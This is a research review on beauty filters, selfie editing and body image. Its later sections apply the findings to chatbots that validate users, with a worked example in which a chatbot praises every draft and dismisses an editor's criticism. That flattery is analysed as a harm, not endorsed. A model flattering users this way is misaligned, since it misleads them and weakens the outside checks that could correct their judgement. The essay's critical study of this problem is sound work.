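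None of the eight studies measured positive body image, which includes body appreciation (accepting and valuing one's body). Positive body image isn't just the opposite of dissatisfaction, since a person can dislike their nose and still be fond of their body as a whole. Researchers who ask only about dissatisfaction, anxiety and shame can find harm or no harm, but they will miss some of the good a filter might do. They will also miss any harm from a filter that makes people less fond of their bodies without changing their complaints.

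### Self-objectification

A filter might also do harm without changing either rating, because people can self-objectify without feeling ugly. Someone could be happy with their face and still spend a meeting wondering how it looks from the side.

The slimming-filter experiment is causal evidence that filters can briefly increase self-objectification. According to Soman and colleagues, people's comparison of themselves with the image statistically accounted for the increases in self-objectification and in the wish to lose weight, but not for the wider gap between actual and ideal body size. If that is right, self-objectification and the gap are at least partly separate effects, and a study that measures only one could miss the other.

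It is less clear that self-objectification then makes people feel less attractive. Ozimek, Lainas and colleagues (2023), in *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem*, surveyed 403 Instagram users, most of them students and women. They proposed the following sequence:

1. People who edit their photos look at themselves as an outsider would, and compare their looks with other people's more often.
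2. Both habits lead them to think of themselves as less attractive.
3. Thinking of themselves as less attractive lowers their self-esteem.

The answers fitted this sequence, but everyone answered all the questions at once, and the answers might fit the reverse sequence just as well. People with low self-esteem may think they are unattractive, worry about how others see them and edit their photos as a result. Ozimek and colleagues acknowledge that feeling unattractive can lead to editing. They also note that self-objectification and comparison may each increase the other, in which case no single order would be correct.

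They point out that people who edit a photo by hand decide for themselves what needs fixing, while a filter decides for them and could draw their attention to a "flaw" they had never noticed. A woman who had no opinion about her jaw might start to think it too wide after seeing it narrower. This would lower her view of her real face directly, even if she disliked the filtered version. The survey doesn't test this idea, but an experiment could ask people about particular features before and after they use a filter that changes only one of them.

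### Feeling false

Filters could also make people uncomfortable because they know the picture isn't really them. On this account, they are bothered that other people are admiring a face that isn't theirs, rather than that their real face falls short. The finding that people who use filters to show their true self are more accepting of themselves fits this account, but it fits the ideal-actual gap equally well.

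Ross found a very strong link between using filters to present an ideal or false self and having an unclear or unstable sense of who one is (a correlation of −.71 with clarity). But Ross combined questions about deceiving others, exploring one's identity, impressing people and showing an ideal self into a single score, so the result can't show whether feeling false in particular damages people's sense of self.

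Other results in the survey raise doubts about the answers. People with a clearer sense of self reported lower wellbeing, contrary to Ross's prediction and to earlier research, and people who used filters to present an ideal or false self reported higher wellbeing. One possible explanation is that some respondents agreed with almost everything. They would score high on filter use and wellbeing but low on clarity, because agreeing with a statement such as "my beliefs about myself often conflict" lowers the clarity score. Ross had already removed 71 of 360 responses for poor quality, including some evidently written with a chatbot.

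The make-up experiments offer a little causal evidence on a related question, whether seeing an inaccurate picture of oneself makes a person feel further from their ideal. Women in Norway rated how accurately the mirror represented them, and the average was 4.8 for the ordinary reflection and 2.7 for the virtual make-up, so they clearly noticed that the face wasn't quite theirs. Yet the make-up didn't widen the gap overall, and it narrowed the gap for women with low self-esteem. An inaccurate picture is evidently not enough to widen it. But these women saw the make-up in private, with nobody else admiring it. People probably feel false mainly when others believe the picture, so a fair test would have to include an audience.

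## Do filters harm people over months, or do unhappy people use them more?

The experiments described so far lasted minutes. To find out what happens over months, researchers give the same people the same questionnaire several times and look at what changes first. If people who edit a lot of selfies later become less happy with their looks, editing may be doing harm. If people who dislike their looks later start editing more, editing may be more of a symptom. If both happen, there is a reinforcing cycle in which insecurity leads people to edit and editing makes them more insecure.

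Different studies have found one of these patterns, both, or neither. The strongest study suggests that selfie editing harms people over six months, but the evidence that unhappiness then leads to more editing is weaker.

### How to tell which came first

Suppose researchers ask several hundred women in January and again in July how much they edit their selfies and how dissatisfied they are with their bodies. In a cross-lagged study, they then estimate two equations:

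July dissatisfaction = a × January dissatisfaction + b × January editing

July editing = c × January editing + d × January dissatisfaction

The cross-lagged coefficients are b and d. If b is positive, then among women who were equally dissatisfied in January, those who edited more that month were more dissatisfied in July. If d is positive, then among women who edited equally in January, those who were more dissatisfied that month edited more in July. In a reinforcing cycle, both are positive.

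A long study is weak evidence about the direction of cause and effect if it ignores how people felt at the start. *The longitudinal associations between appearance-focused social network site use and body dissatisfaction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,999 Chinese college students for a year. Students who looked at more content about attractive faces, bodies and clothes at the start were slightly more dissatisfied with their bodies at the end (a coefficient of 0.10). But the analysis didn't account for their initial dissatisfaction, so they may have been just as dissatisfied before the year began.

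Even a study that accounts for earlier dissatisfaction can mislead, because a single answer may not reflect how someone usually feels. Suppose Lin edits most of her selfies and usually rates her dissatisfaction 5 out of 7, while Jia seldom edits and usually rates hers 3. In January Lin is having a good week and Jia a bad one, and both answer 4. By July they are back to 5 and 3. The equation treats them as having started equal, and Lin, who edited more, is now more dissatisfied, so b comes out positive even though editing affected neither of them.

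Hamaker and colleagues developed a version of the model that deals with this problem. It splits each answer into the person's usual level, which statisticians call a random intercept, and the deviation from that level at the time. Suppose a third woman, Mei, scores 2, 4 and 3 for editing in three surveys, and 3, 3 and 6 for dissatisfaction. Her averages are 3 and 4, so her deviations are:

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
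|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Dissatisfaction | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Mei was less dissatisfied than usual after a period of editing less than usual, and more dissatisfied after a period of editing more. If many people show this pattern, the lasting difference between women like Lin and women like Jia can't explain it, because the model compares each woman with herself. The software estimates everyone's usual level together rather than averaging three answers, but the idea is the same. The method needs at least three surveys because two aren't enough to separate a usual level from a change.

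A random-intercept study is therefore better evidence of harm than a plain cross-lagged one, but it isn't an experiment, so something else could explain the result. A break-up, for example, could make someone edit more in July and dislike her body more by the following January. The method can also miss harm. If years of editing had permanently raised Lin's dissatisfaction from 3 to 5, the model would treat 5 as her usual level and leave out the increase.

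### Editing and posting

Wang and colleagues surveyed 767 pupils aged 12 to 19 at four Chinese schools twice. According to NewsLab's summary, pupils who edited more selfies showed more self-objectification and more concern about their appearance later. Pupils who were more dissatisfied with their faces also went on to edit more, so for the face the study found a link in both directions.

How often pupils posted selfies predicted neither self-objectification nor appearance concerns. Viewing other people's selfies predicted later self-objectification and facial dissatisfaction, but not body dissatisfaction. With only two surveys, the study can't rule out the problem of Lin and Jia. Its editing score also counted cropping, which doesn't improve a person's appearance.

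Posting looked harmless here, but students in the experiments by Mills and colleagues and by Wick and Keel felt worse after posting. Felig and Goldenberg (2023) offer a good explanation in *Selfie-Evaluation*, which pooled 55 studies of how people who take, edit or post selfies see themselves. People who took and posted more selfies tended to feel better about their looks, while those who edited more felt worse about their looks and about themselves in general. These links did not vary reliably with age or gender, but they did vary with study design.

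About three-quarters of the studies were correlational. Felig, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, explains that people who already feel good about themselves take more selfies, so selfies seem to go with confidence in surveys. When experimenters randomly choose who takes a selfie, the group includes people who would rather not, and taking one makes people feel worse on average. The same could apply to posting. A teenager who posts a selfie has usually decided that it is good enough, but Wick and Keel's students didn't get to make that decision.

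Felig adds that editing looks harmful in both surveys and experiments. The selfie experiments covered earlier support this less clearly, since none showed that editing alone makes people feel worse. The meta-analysis is good evidence that people who edit tend to think less of themselves, but it mostly can't show whether the editing or the low self-image came first.

### Filters and appearance anxiety

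*Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, by Ma and colleagues, comes closest to measuring beauty filter use over time. They surveyed 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart. The women rated how anxious they were about their appearance and how much they agreed with statements such as one about always using a filter before posting a selfie.

Women who used filters more in the first survey were more anxious in the second (0.45), after accounting for their earlier anxiety, age, education and body mass index. Women who were more anxious in the first survey also used filters more in the second (0.28). We would expect this pattern if filter use and anxiety reinforced each other, though the link from filter use to later anxiety was, if anything, stronger.

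But two other habits showed roughly the same pattern. Searching for advice on topics such as skincare and weight loss predicted later anxiety with a coefficient of 0.38, and posting about one's looks to get likes and comments predicted it with a coefficient of 0.50. Anxiety also predicted both habits in return. The pattern may therefore not be specific to filters. Women who think a lot about their looks may do all three and also be anxious.

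The correlations give another reason for caution. Filter use in the first survey was more strongly correlated with anxiety in the second (.57) than anxiety in the first was (.47), even though both surveys used the same anxiety questions. It would be surprising if filter use really predicted a woman's future anxiety better than her present anxiety does. More likely, her answers about anxiety vary a lot from one occasion to the next. Her answers in the first survey would then be a poor measure of how anxious she usually is, and her filter use would provide some of the missing information, as Lin's did.

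Ma and colleagues recognise that two surveys can't separate change within a woman from lasting differences between women. They checked their results by assuming that lasting differences made up 25%, 40% or 55% of the variation in the answers. The paths stayed positive in both directions under all three assumptions, which supports the general pattern, but their size depended on the assumption. The study also didn't measure depression, self-esteem or perfectionism, any of which could contribute to both filter use and anxiety.

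Ma and colleagues suggest that anxious women use filters partly because they fear other people's judgement. This fear accounted for only a small part of the link between anxiety and filter use (0.06), and its role wasn't reliably weaker among women who knew more about how such pictures are edited. They measured the fear and the anxiety at the same time, and the answers were at least as consistent with fear leading to anxiety.

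### Changes within the same woman

Feng, He and colleagues (2026) used the random-intercept method in *Editing selfies, eroding satisfaction*. They surveyed 1,160 Chinese women, aged 16 to 43, three times at six-month intervals, asking how often they edited their photos and how much they changed them.

When a woman edited more than she usually did, she tended to be less satisfied with her body six months later. This was true for both measures of editing and in both halves of the year, with coefficients between −0.25 and −0.45. The researchers describe these effects as large.

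These coefficients are large for this kind of model. In a random-intercept model, a standard deviation is the typical amount a person varies around their own average, which is smaller than the typical difference between people. Suppose women's satisfaction typically varies by half a point in this way. A coefficient of −0.45 then means that a woman whose editing rises by one standard deviation would be a little under a quarter of a point less satisfied half a year later. We can't directly compare this with the effects in the laboratory experiments, which are measured against the differences between people.

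The reverse path was less consistent. Women who were less satisfied than usual went on to edit more in the second half of the year (−0.15 to −0.21), but not in the first (−0.04 for how often they edited and 0.07 for how much, neither statistically significant). The abstract doesn't explain the difference. The −0.04 estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a weak effect, but the 0.07 is in the opposite direction from what a cycle would require.

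Feng and colleagues conclude that editing and dissatisfaction reinforce each other within a person. They observed one full cycle, in which women edited more, became less satisfied and then edited more again. A cycle starting with dissatisfaction should also have appeared during the year, but they did not find its first step, from dissatisfaction to more editing.

Still, this is the best evidence so far that editing hurts people over months. The sample is large, the method controls for lasting differences between women, and editing predicted later dissatisfaction every time the researchers tested for it. The main remaining doubt is whether something else that changed in these women's lives, such as a new relationship or weight gain, made them both edit more and like their bodies less.

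### Teenagers outside China

The evidence is much less clear for teenagers elsewhere. Lonergan's thesis, *Reel life*, followed Australian adolescents for two years and asked them about digitally retouching their selfies. Those who retouched more at the start weren't more worried about their weight and shape two years later, nor did the more worried teenagers go on to retouch more.

There were indirect paths, however. Adolescents who worried more about weight and shape at the start self-objectified more after a year, and those who self-objectified more were retouching more by the end of the second year. A separate analysis found a path from retouching at the start, through worry about weight and shape a year later, to eating disorders after two years, although retouching had no direct link to eating disorders. So this thesis offers a little support for both directions, but it found no direct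 link in either.

*Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media* (Kvardova, Machackova and colleagues, 2025) used the random-intercept method with 2,500 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 16, surveyed in June 2021, December 2021 and June 2022. The adolescents reported how much they and the people they followed posted, shared, commented on or liked content about ideal bodies, diets and getting lean or muscular. When this activity rose above an adolescent's usual level, their body dissatisfaction didn't rise six months later, and greater dissatisfaction didn't lead to more activity. The results were the same for girls and boys.

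This study is well designed, but none of its questions covered filters or editing. The questions on dissatisfaction covered only the figure, thighs, abdomen, hips and buttocks, so a teenager who had come to hate her nose could have shown no change in her score. Most of the adolescents were fairly happy with their bodies, and only about one in ten were dissatisfied. Fewer than half completed the third survey, and those most involved with this sort of content were more likely to drop out before it.

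Kvardova and colleagues suggest that teenagers may be so used to such content that a bit more of it has little effect. If people get used to filters in the same way, the harm from a single laboratory session would not reliably predict the harm from a year of use. But Feng's results count against this, at least for women who edit their own pictures.

An American study found links in both directions. Maheux, Burnell and Choukas-Bradley, in *Bidirectional associations between online and offline appearance concerns during early-to-middle adolescence* (2024), surveyed 1,582 eighth graders three times within one school year. They asked how conscious the students were of looking attractive to an audience on social media, which can go with editing photos but also with choosing them carefully, so this study didn't measure editing alone either.

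Simply Psychology's *Online And Offline Appearance Concerns During Early-To-Middle Adolescence* reports that when students became more conscious of their looks online than usual, they later felt less attractive in general, and that when they felt less attractive than usual, they later became more conscious of their looks online. These results held after the researchers controlled for time spent on social media. Students who became more preoccupied with their online looks also came to base more of their self-worth on appearance.

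Among the American girls, a rise in self-objectification came before a rise in concern about online looks, and not the other way round. In Wang's study, by contrast, editing came before self-objectification, but Wang's method couldn't separate changes within a person from differences between people.

In a summary of the American study for the research centre where Maheux is a fellow, Yoon describes a cycle of growing appearance concerns. That's a fair reading, but all the students came from a single school district in Florida. The surveys took place in October 2020, January 2021 and March 2021, when the pandemic had made school and social life unusual. Many students also dropped out of the study, especially those from poorer families and students of colour.

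Most of these studies measure only unhappiness with one's looks. *Longitudinal Change in Appearance-Related Social Media Consciousness and Depressive Symptoms* looked at low mood more broadly in 1,594 adolescents, also with a random-intercept model. When adolescents became more conscious of their looks online, their depressive symptoms later rose (about 0.24). The reverse path wasn't statistically significant, so in this sample, general unhappiness doesn't seem to have made people preoccupied with their online looks.

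### Why do the results differ?

The table shows the six studies that tested both directions. A positive number means more of one thing predicted more of the other, so the signs for Feng's study are reversed to show dissatisfaction.

| Study | Measure | Surveys | Use or online concern → later dissatisfaction or anxiety | Dissatisfaction or anxiety → later use or online concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
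| Wang and colleagues | Selfie editing | 2 | Yes | Yes, for the face |
| Ma and colleagues | Filter use | 2, over six months | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Feng and colleagues* | Selfie editing | 3, over a year | 0.25 to 0.45 | About 0, then 0.15 to 0.21 |
| *Reel life* | Selfie retouching | Start and two years later | No direct link | No direct link |
| Kvardova and colleagues* | Activity around body content | 3, over a year | 0.01, then 0.04 | 0.01, then 0.00 |
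| Maheux and colleagues* | Concern about online looks | 3, over one school year | Yes | Yes |

*Random-intercept model.

The choice of model explains less than one might expect. Kvardova and colleagues attribute to it the difference between their results and those of Jarman and colleagues, who followed 1,911 Australian adolescents for a year and used the plain method. According to the abstract for the *ANZAED 2021 Hybrid Conference* (2021), adolescents who used social media more later compared themselves with others more and adopted thin ideals, which in turn predicted lower body satisfaction.

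Lasting differences between people could produce a chain like that. Czech adolescents who were generally more active around body content had adopted the ideals on social media more strongly (a correlation of .47), and those who had adopted them more strongly were more dissatisfied (.61). But the more active adolescents weren't more dissatisfied on average (−.02), so there was no direct link even before the method removed lasting differences. Feng used the same method and found strong effects, so removing lasting differences doesn't always make the link disappear.

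What the researchers measured seems to matter more. Wang, Ma and Feng each asked people about changing their own pictures and found that it predicted later trouble. Kvardova asked as much about diets and other people's bodies as about the participants themselves. This fits the laboratory result that a slimming filter affected people more when they saw it on their own face than when they watched someone else use it.

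*Reel life* doesn't fit that explanation, since Lonergan did ask about retouching. The two-year interval may be the reason instead. A 14-year-old's editing habits can change completely by 16, and a drop in satisfaction that lasts six months would be over long before the final survey. The indirect paths through the one-year survey are at least consistent with shorter-lived effects. Even six months between surveys could be too long for some effects. Maheux and colleagues surveyed their students every two or three months.

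Age is a weaker explanation. Feng and Ma studied mostly adult women, and the Czech and Australian studies covered adolescents, but Wang found effects in pupils as young as 12. Felig and Goldenberg found no reliable difference by age.

The role of country is harder to dismiss. All three studies in which editing or filter use predicted later dissatisfaction or anxiety come from China, where Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, builds beauty filters into the camera. Editing may have a stronger effect where nearly everyone's pictures are flattering, or researchers elsewhere may have measured it less well. Repeating Feng's study in another country would help settle this.

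### How strong is the cycle?

The evidence for the two parts of the cycle is uneven. One strong study and two weaker ones support the claim that editing leads to dissatisfaction, with *Reel life* as the main exception. The two weaker studies also support the claim that dissatisfaction leads to editing, but only half of the strong study does.

Tiggemann and colleagues also tested the reverse step in one small experiment. The women who felt worse after seeing thin models didn't edit more than the others. The test was limited because the researchers had told everyone to edit, and the bad feeling was only minutes old. Someone who has disliked her face for months may behave differently.

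Even if both steps are real, the cycle may not get far by itself. Take Feng's coefficients at face value and suppose that a woman's editing rises one standard deviation above her usual level. Six months later her satisfaction is 0.25 to 0.45 standard deviations below its usual level. Six months after that, this drop has raised her editing by:

0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.04 at the low end

0.45 × 0.21 ≈ 0.09 at the high end

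After a year, the cycle has produced a further increase less than a tenth as large as the original one. With Ma's larger coefficients, it would be about an eighth as large (0.45 × 0.28 ≈ 0.13). An effect that shrinks this much with each turn soon dies out, unless habit or something else keeps the editing going. These numbers don't support the idea that the average user gets steadily worse, which the word "cycle" can suggest.

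The average scores don't show a steady worsening either. The women in Ma's study were slightly less anxious after six months (3.10 on a five-point scale, down from 3.38) and used filters about as much as before. Body dissatisfaction among the Czech adolescents barely changed over the year. These averages could hide a minority whose editing and unhappiness reinforce each other, but the researchers didn't look for such a group.

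Editing could keep harming people even though the link from dissatisfaction back to more editing is weak. If editing makes someone less satisfied six months later, a person who edits every week out of habit would keep getting that effect.

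## What should filter findings lead us to expect from a validating chatbot?

A beauty filter shows people a more attractive version of their own face. A chatbot that praises a user's plan describes the plan as it stands, so a user who believes the praise has no improved version to envy. Filters can widen the gap between people's ideal and actual selves, but praise should narrow it at first, because people who believe it will rate their actual selves higher.

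Any harm like the harm from filters should therefore come later, once the praise stops or something contradicts it. Chatbots that rewrite a user's words are an exception because they put an improved version next to the original, much as a filter does, and the user may think less of the original straight away.

### A worked example

Suppose Ravi writes short stories and rates his writing a 4 on a seven-point scale, but would like to be a 6. (All numbers here are invented.) He spends a month showing his drafts to a chatbot that praises every one, and comes to think he is a 5. He then sends his best story to a magazine, and the editor replies that it is nowhere near ready. Several things could then happen to his ratings.

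| Stage | Actual | Ideal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| After a month of praise | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| After the rejection, if he goes back to his old opinion | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| After the rejection, if he stops trusting his own judgement | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| After the rejection, if the praise also raised his ambitions | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| After the rejection, if he decides the editor is wrong | 5 | 6 | 1 |

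A study that ended after the month of praise would find that the chatbot had halved Ravi's gap. Only a later measurement could show whether he ended up where he started or worse off.

If Ravi decides the editor is wrong, he keeps the smallest gap, but this may be the worst outcome. If most editors would give his stories a 4, he overrates them by a point and has dismissed the one person who could have helped him improve them. The gap doesn't show how accurately people see themselves, so researchers also need ratings from someone else. This is less of a problem with filters, since few people believe they really look like their filtered image.

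### Ideas and conduct have no mirror

Someone who uses a filter will usually see their real face again the same day, but Ravi might not write to an editor for a year. If he asks a chatbot whether he treated his sister fairly, he may never get an outside check, because the only other witness is his sister, and he already thinks she is being unreasonable.

This could make chatbots less harmful than filters. People who are never contradicted don't experience the drop, and a little unearned confidence might keep Ravi writing long enough to improve.

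It could also make chatbots worse, because mistakes have time to grow. Suppose each week of praise raised Ravi's rating of his work by 0.1 points and nothing else changed it. A weekly check that fully corrected him would keep the error to 0.1 points. Without a check, the error would reach 2.6 points after 26 weeks, and by then he might have left his job to write. But the effect of praise could level off after a week or two, and then a late check would do no more damage than an early one.

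A chatbot can also give someone reasons to dismiss a correction, which a beauty filter can't do. After someone looks in the mirror, a filter can only hide their face again. If Ravi pastes the editor's letter into the conversation, the chatbot can tell him that the editor missed the point.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, note that people often flatter each other in meetings or classrooms, where bystanders can ridicule it. A chatbot's flattery usually reaches one person with nobody watching. Du and colleagues expect such praise to raise people's confidence in the short term and make them overconfident in the long term. They expect more harm when the praise draws on what the user has told the chatbot before, and less when the chatbot also asks users to justify their reasoning or consider alternatives. They offer no data for any of this. But a chatbot that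 asked Ravi what an editor might object to would supply part of the check that bystanders provide, which a beauty filter cannot do.

Validation can also affect the gap between the actual and ought selves, which filters barely affect. If a chatbot persuades someone that they did nothing wrong, Higgins's theory implies that they should feel less guilty. That's good for people who blame themselves unfairly. But if they were at fault, the guilt might have led them to apologise, and losing it hurts the person they wronged. Filter research can't help predict this kind of harm, because smoothing your skin in a photo doesn't wrong anyone.

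### Five predictions

If validating chatbots affect people as beauty filters do, we should expect the following:

1. After a period of validation, people think less of their unvalidated selves than they did before it began.
2. People's standard for how others should respond to them rises, so ordinary responses seem less satisfying.
3. Insecurity leads people to seek validation, and the validation makes them more insecure, in a reinforcing cycle.
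4. The risk depends on how much self-esteem people had beforehand.
5. Knowing that the praise is exaggerated gives people little protection.

The best-supported prediction is that constant validation will make people think less of their unvalidated selves. Feng and colleagues found that women who edited their photos more than usual were less satisfied with their bodies six months later. In the British make-up experiment, confident women rated their actual looks lower after seeing an altered face. To apply this to chatbots, we have to assume that people distinguish their validated selves from their unvalidated ones, as they do a filtered face from a bare one. This is plausible for someone whose chatbot polishes their emails, because they can compare the drafts. Someone who receives only praise has nothing to compare until the praise stops or something outside the chat contradicts it. If their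 opinion of themselves then returns to what it was before the praise, the prediction is wrong.

There is less evidence that filters raise people's standards. Heavy users in Delhi said filters had raised theirs, and people who tried the slimming filter reported a larger gap between their current and ideal body size. But neither make-up experiment found a reliable rise in ideals. People may see a flattering image without making it their standard. Soman and colleagues describe "protective filtering", in which people reject or reinterpret threatening information about appearance, but they didn't measure it in any of their eight studies.

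The prediction also goes beyond the filter findings, which concern people's standards for their own faces, not for their friends' behaviour. It assumes that people judge a friend's reply and a chatbot's by the same standard. They might not, just as people don't usually fault an accountant for being slower at arithmetic than a calculator.

A reinforcing cycle would need editing to cause dissatisfaction and dissatisfaction to cause editing, and the filter studies provide better evidence for the first effect than for the second. Feng's estimates also imply that the cycle would fade quickly without something else to sustain it. Insecurity might lead to chatbot use more reliably than it leads to editing, since asking for reassurance takes seconds and doesn't require a photo. But it's less clear that validation would then increase insecurity, because it should at first reduce it. For a cycle to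 form, the relief would have to wear off and leave people more insecure than before.

The make-up experiments are the main reason to expect prior self-esteem to matter. In both countries, the altered face helped women with higher appearance self-esteem less, or harmed them more. If chatbots work the same way, insecure people would get the most immediate comfort, and so have the most reason to come back, while confident people might feel worse. But the confident women preferred their bare faces to the made-up ones, and confident people have no similar reason to dislike praise, because they already agree with it. The extra comfort for insecure people could carry over to chatbots even if the harm to confident people doesn't. Niu's experiment found no difference by self-esteem, which is a reason to doubt both effects.

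Niu's students also provide the best evidence that knowing about a filter doesn't cancel its effect. Nearly all of them knew the face was filtered, and those who noticed the most improvement felt best. But a filtered picture looks the same whether or not people know it's filtered. Praise is informative only if the chatbot would have responded differently to worse work, so a user who knows that it praises everything should learn nothing from it. The finding therefore applies to chatbots only if people are affected by praise they don't believe.

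### Which filter findings shouldn't carry over?

Some of the harms of filters depend on faces and bodies. Filters such as Bold Glamour push different faces towards the same narrow ideal. A validating chatbot doesn't push users towards a single ideal, because it can tell one user that leaving a job was brave and another that staying was wise. Rewriting is again a partial exception, since people whose chatbots polish all their prose might come to prefer the same smooth style.

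Self-objectification shouldn't carry over either, since most conversations with chatbots aren't about the user's body. Someone who uploads a selfie and asks for a score out of ten is an exception, but that is very close to using a filter.

Filter research also gives no good reason to expect validating chatbots to harm women more than men. Most of the experiments recruited only or mainly women, so they provide little evidence of how the sexes differ. Even for selfies, Felig and Goldenberg found no reliable difference by gender. Chatbot researchers should recruit both men and women to test for a difference.

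The most important findings that don't carry over directly to chatbots are the effects of posting, which are among the clearest short-term harms in the selfie experiments. In Wick and Keel's experiment, students felt worse about their bodies after posting an edited selfie, but not after editing one in private. Conversations with chatbots are usually private too, so the selfie experiments give little reason to expect people to feel worse right after them. The experiments may be more relevant to what people do next, such as sending a story to a magazine because a chatbot praised it.

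### The rival forecast: inflated praise

Psychologists have also studied what happens when people praise and reassure each other. This research is arguably a better guide to chatbots than filter research, because it concerns words about a real person instead of an altered picture.

Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, studied inflated praise, such as telling a child that they did "incredibly well" instead of "well". They first asked 712 adults, mostly parents, to write down what they would say to six imaginary children. The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children with low self-esteem and 18% for children with high self-esteem. The researchers then filmed 114 parents giving their own children maths exercises at home. Children with lower self-esteem again received more inflated praise, even after the researchers accounted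 for how many answers were right.

To find out what such praise does, the researchers asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 to copy a Van Gogh painting at a science museum. Each child then got a note from a fictitious "professional painter". The researchers randomly chose whether the note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful" or didn't comment on its quality. The children then chose four times between hard and easy pictures to draw. The experimenter warned them that they might make many mistakes on the hard ones but would learn a lot.

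For each standard deviation lower in self-esteem, children chose about 0.3 fewer hard pictures out of four after inflated praise and about 0.3 more after modest praise. Compared with modest praise, inflated praise discouraged children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average and encouraged those more than half a standard deviation above it. If self-esteem scores follow a bell curve, about a tenth of children are in the discouraged group and three-tenths in the encouraged one. Adding the word "incredibly" may therefore have helped more children than it hurt, but the children it hurt had low self-esteem, and adults are most likely to use inflated praise with such children.

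The researchers think that inflated praise sets a high standard, which children with low self-esteem are afraid of failing to meet. They ruled out two other explanations, because the children found inflated praise as sincere as modest praise and didn't take it as a sign that the painter thought they had little ability. But the researchers didn't ask what standard the children felt they had to meet, so their explanation is an inference.

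A later experiment gives only partial support. Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022), in *Parental praise and children's exploration*, asked 202 children to copy a line in virtual reality without being able to see what they had drawn. Halfway through, a parent told them over headphones that they had done well or incredibly well, or didn't comment on their performance. Compared with no praise, modest praise led children with lower self-esteem to vary their movements more after a failure, which might help them find one that works. Inflated praise didn't have this effect, which makes it less useful than modest praise but not necessarily harmful. Modest praise also led children with higher self-esteem to explore less, and all the effects were small.

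*When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017) provides some evidence about longer periods. It followed 120 pairs of Dutch parents and children aged 7 to 11, and found that parents' inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem. Combined with the finding that adults inflate their praise for insecure children, this suggests a cycle in which an adult sees that a child is insecure, praises too much and makes the insecurity worse. A chatbot that responded to signs of insecurity with stronger praise could create the same cycle. However, the parents weren't randomly assigned to a way of praising, so the families may have differed in other respects.

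Children can also draw conclusions from praise when they see who else gets it. In *You did incredibly well!*, 63 children read about pairs of pupils who got the same number of questions right but received different praise from their teacher. The researchers conclude that inflated praise can make pupils from poorer backgrounds seem less smart but more hardworking. Someone alone with a chatbot can't make this comparison, because they don't see it praise other people's café plans.

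### The rival forecast: praise that feels wrong

The psychologist William Swann argues that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when their opinion of themselves is low. He calls this self-verification. A stable view of oneself makes the world more predictable, so praise that contradicts it is unsettling. In one experiment that Swann (1997) describes, people with positive views of themselves preferred to meet someone with a favourable impression of them, and people with negative views preferred someone with an unfavourable one. Swann reports more than a dozen replications.

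*The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes experiments in which people chose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. When they had to choose quickly, or while rehearsing a phone number, even people with negative views of themselves chose the favourable one. They chose the unfavourable one only when they had time to think. In another study, participants thought aloud while choosing, and those with negative views of themselves tended to like the praise at first and then doubt that it was correct.

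Chatbot users can reread an answer as often as they like, so on this account their pleasure should fade once they think about it. But insecure people don't simply reject praise. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) pooled studies that compared self-enhancement, the tendency to prefer positive feedback whatever one thinks of oneself, with the tendency to prefer feedback that matches one's own view. The table gives the average effects as correlations.

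| Response to feedback | Prefers positive feedback | Prefers matching feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, such as whether it is accurate | .18 | .30 |
| Feelings | .29 | .13 |
| Choice of feedback or evaluator | .22 | .25 |

People's thoughts about feedback depended more on whether it matched their view of themselves, while their feelings depended more on whether it was positive. Someone can therefore doubt a compliment and still enjoy it, as the prediction about knowledge requires. But the evidence for doubt is weaker than the table suggests. When people judged whether feedback was accurate, these two influences were almost equal (.31 and .33). This implies that people with low opinions of themselves find praise and criticism about equally believable.

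Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013) question the finding about feelings in *Consistency over flattery* because it relies on self-reports. Ashokkumar and Swann write that in the 2013 experiment, people with negative self-views showed signs of feeling threatened in their blood pressure, expressions and posture when they received positive feedback. People may therefore tell researchers that they enjoyed a chatbot's praise even though it also made them uneasy.

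The effect of praise also depends on how people think about it. In research that Ashokkumar and Swann review, people with low self-esteem wrote about why their partner admired them, based on a past compliment. They became happier and felt better about themselves, and the effects were still there two weeks later. Other research found that people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone when they thought about it in concrete terms and didn't relate it to their overall view of themselves. A chatbot that explains which sentence in a story works, and why, might therefore avoid the doubts that "this is brilliant" would provoke.

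### The rival forecast: reassurance that doesn't last

Research on reassurance-seeking describes a cycle more directly than the filter studies do. In 1976, Coyne proposed that some mildly unhappy people ask others whether they truly care about them, doubt that the "yes" they hear is sincere, and ask again. Eventually the others get tired of this and withdraw, and the unhappy people become more depressed. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* adds that people keep asking because each answer briefly reduces their anxiety, which rewards the asking.

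There is reasonable evidence that seeking a lot of reassurance comes before depression. In one of the six studies in *Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, Joiner and Metalsky (2001) followed people who had no symptoms at first, and those who later developed symptoms of depression had sought more reassurance at the start. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) pooled 38 studies with 6,973 people and found a correlation of .32 between reassurance-seeking and depression measured at the same time. The correlation between reassurance-seeking and rejection was only .14, in 16 studies, so there is weaker support for the claim that other people withdraw from those who seek reassurance.

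That claim matters a great deal for chatbots because they don't tire of repeated requests for reassurance. Haeffel, Voelz and Joiner (2007), in *Vulnerability to depressive symptoms*, surveyed 111 American students twice, five weeks apart. Students who sought a lot of reassurance became more depressed only if they also became less satisfied with the support they got from others. This combination explained a modest amount of additional variation in later depressive symptoms, about three percentage points. Anxiety did not show the same pattern.

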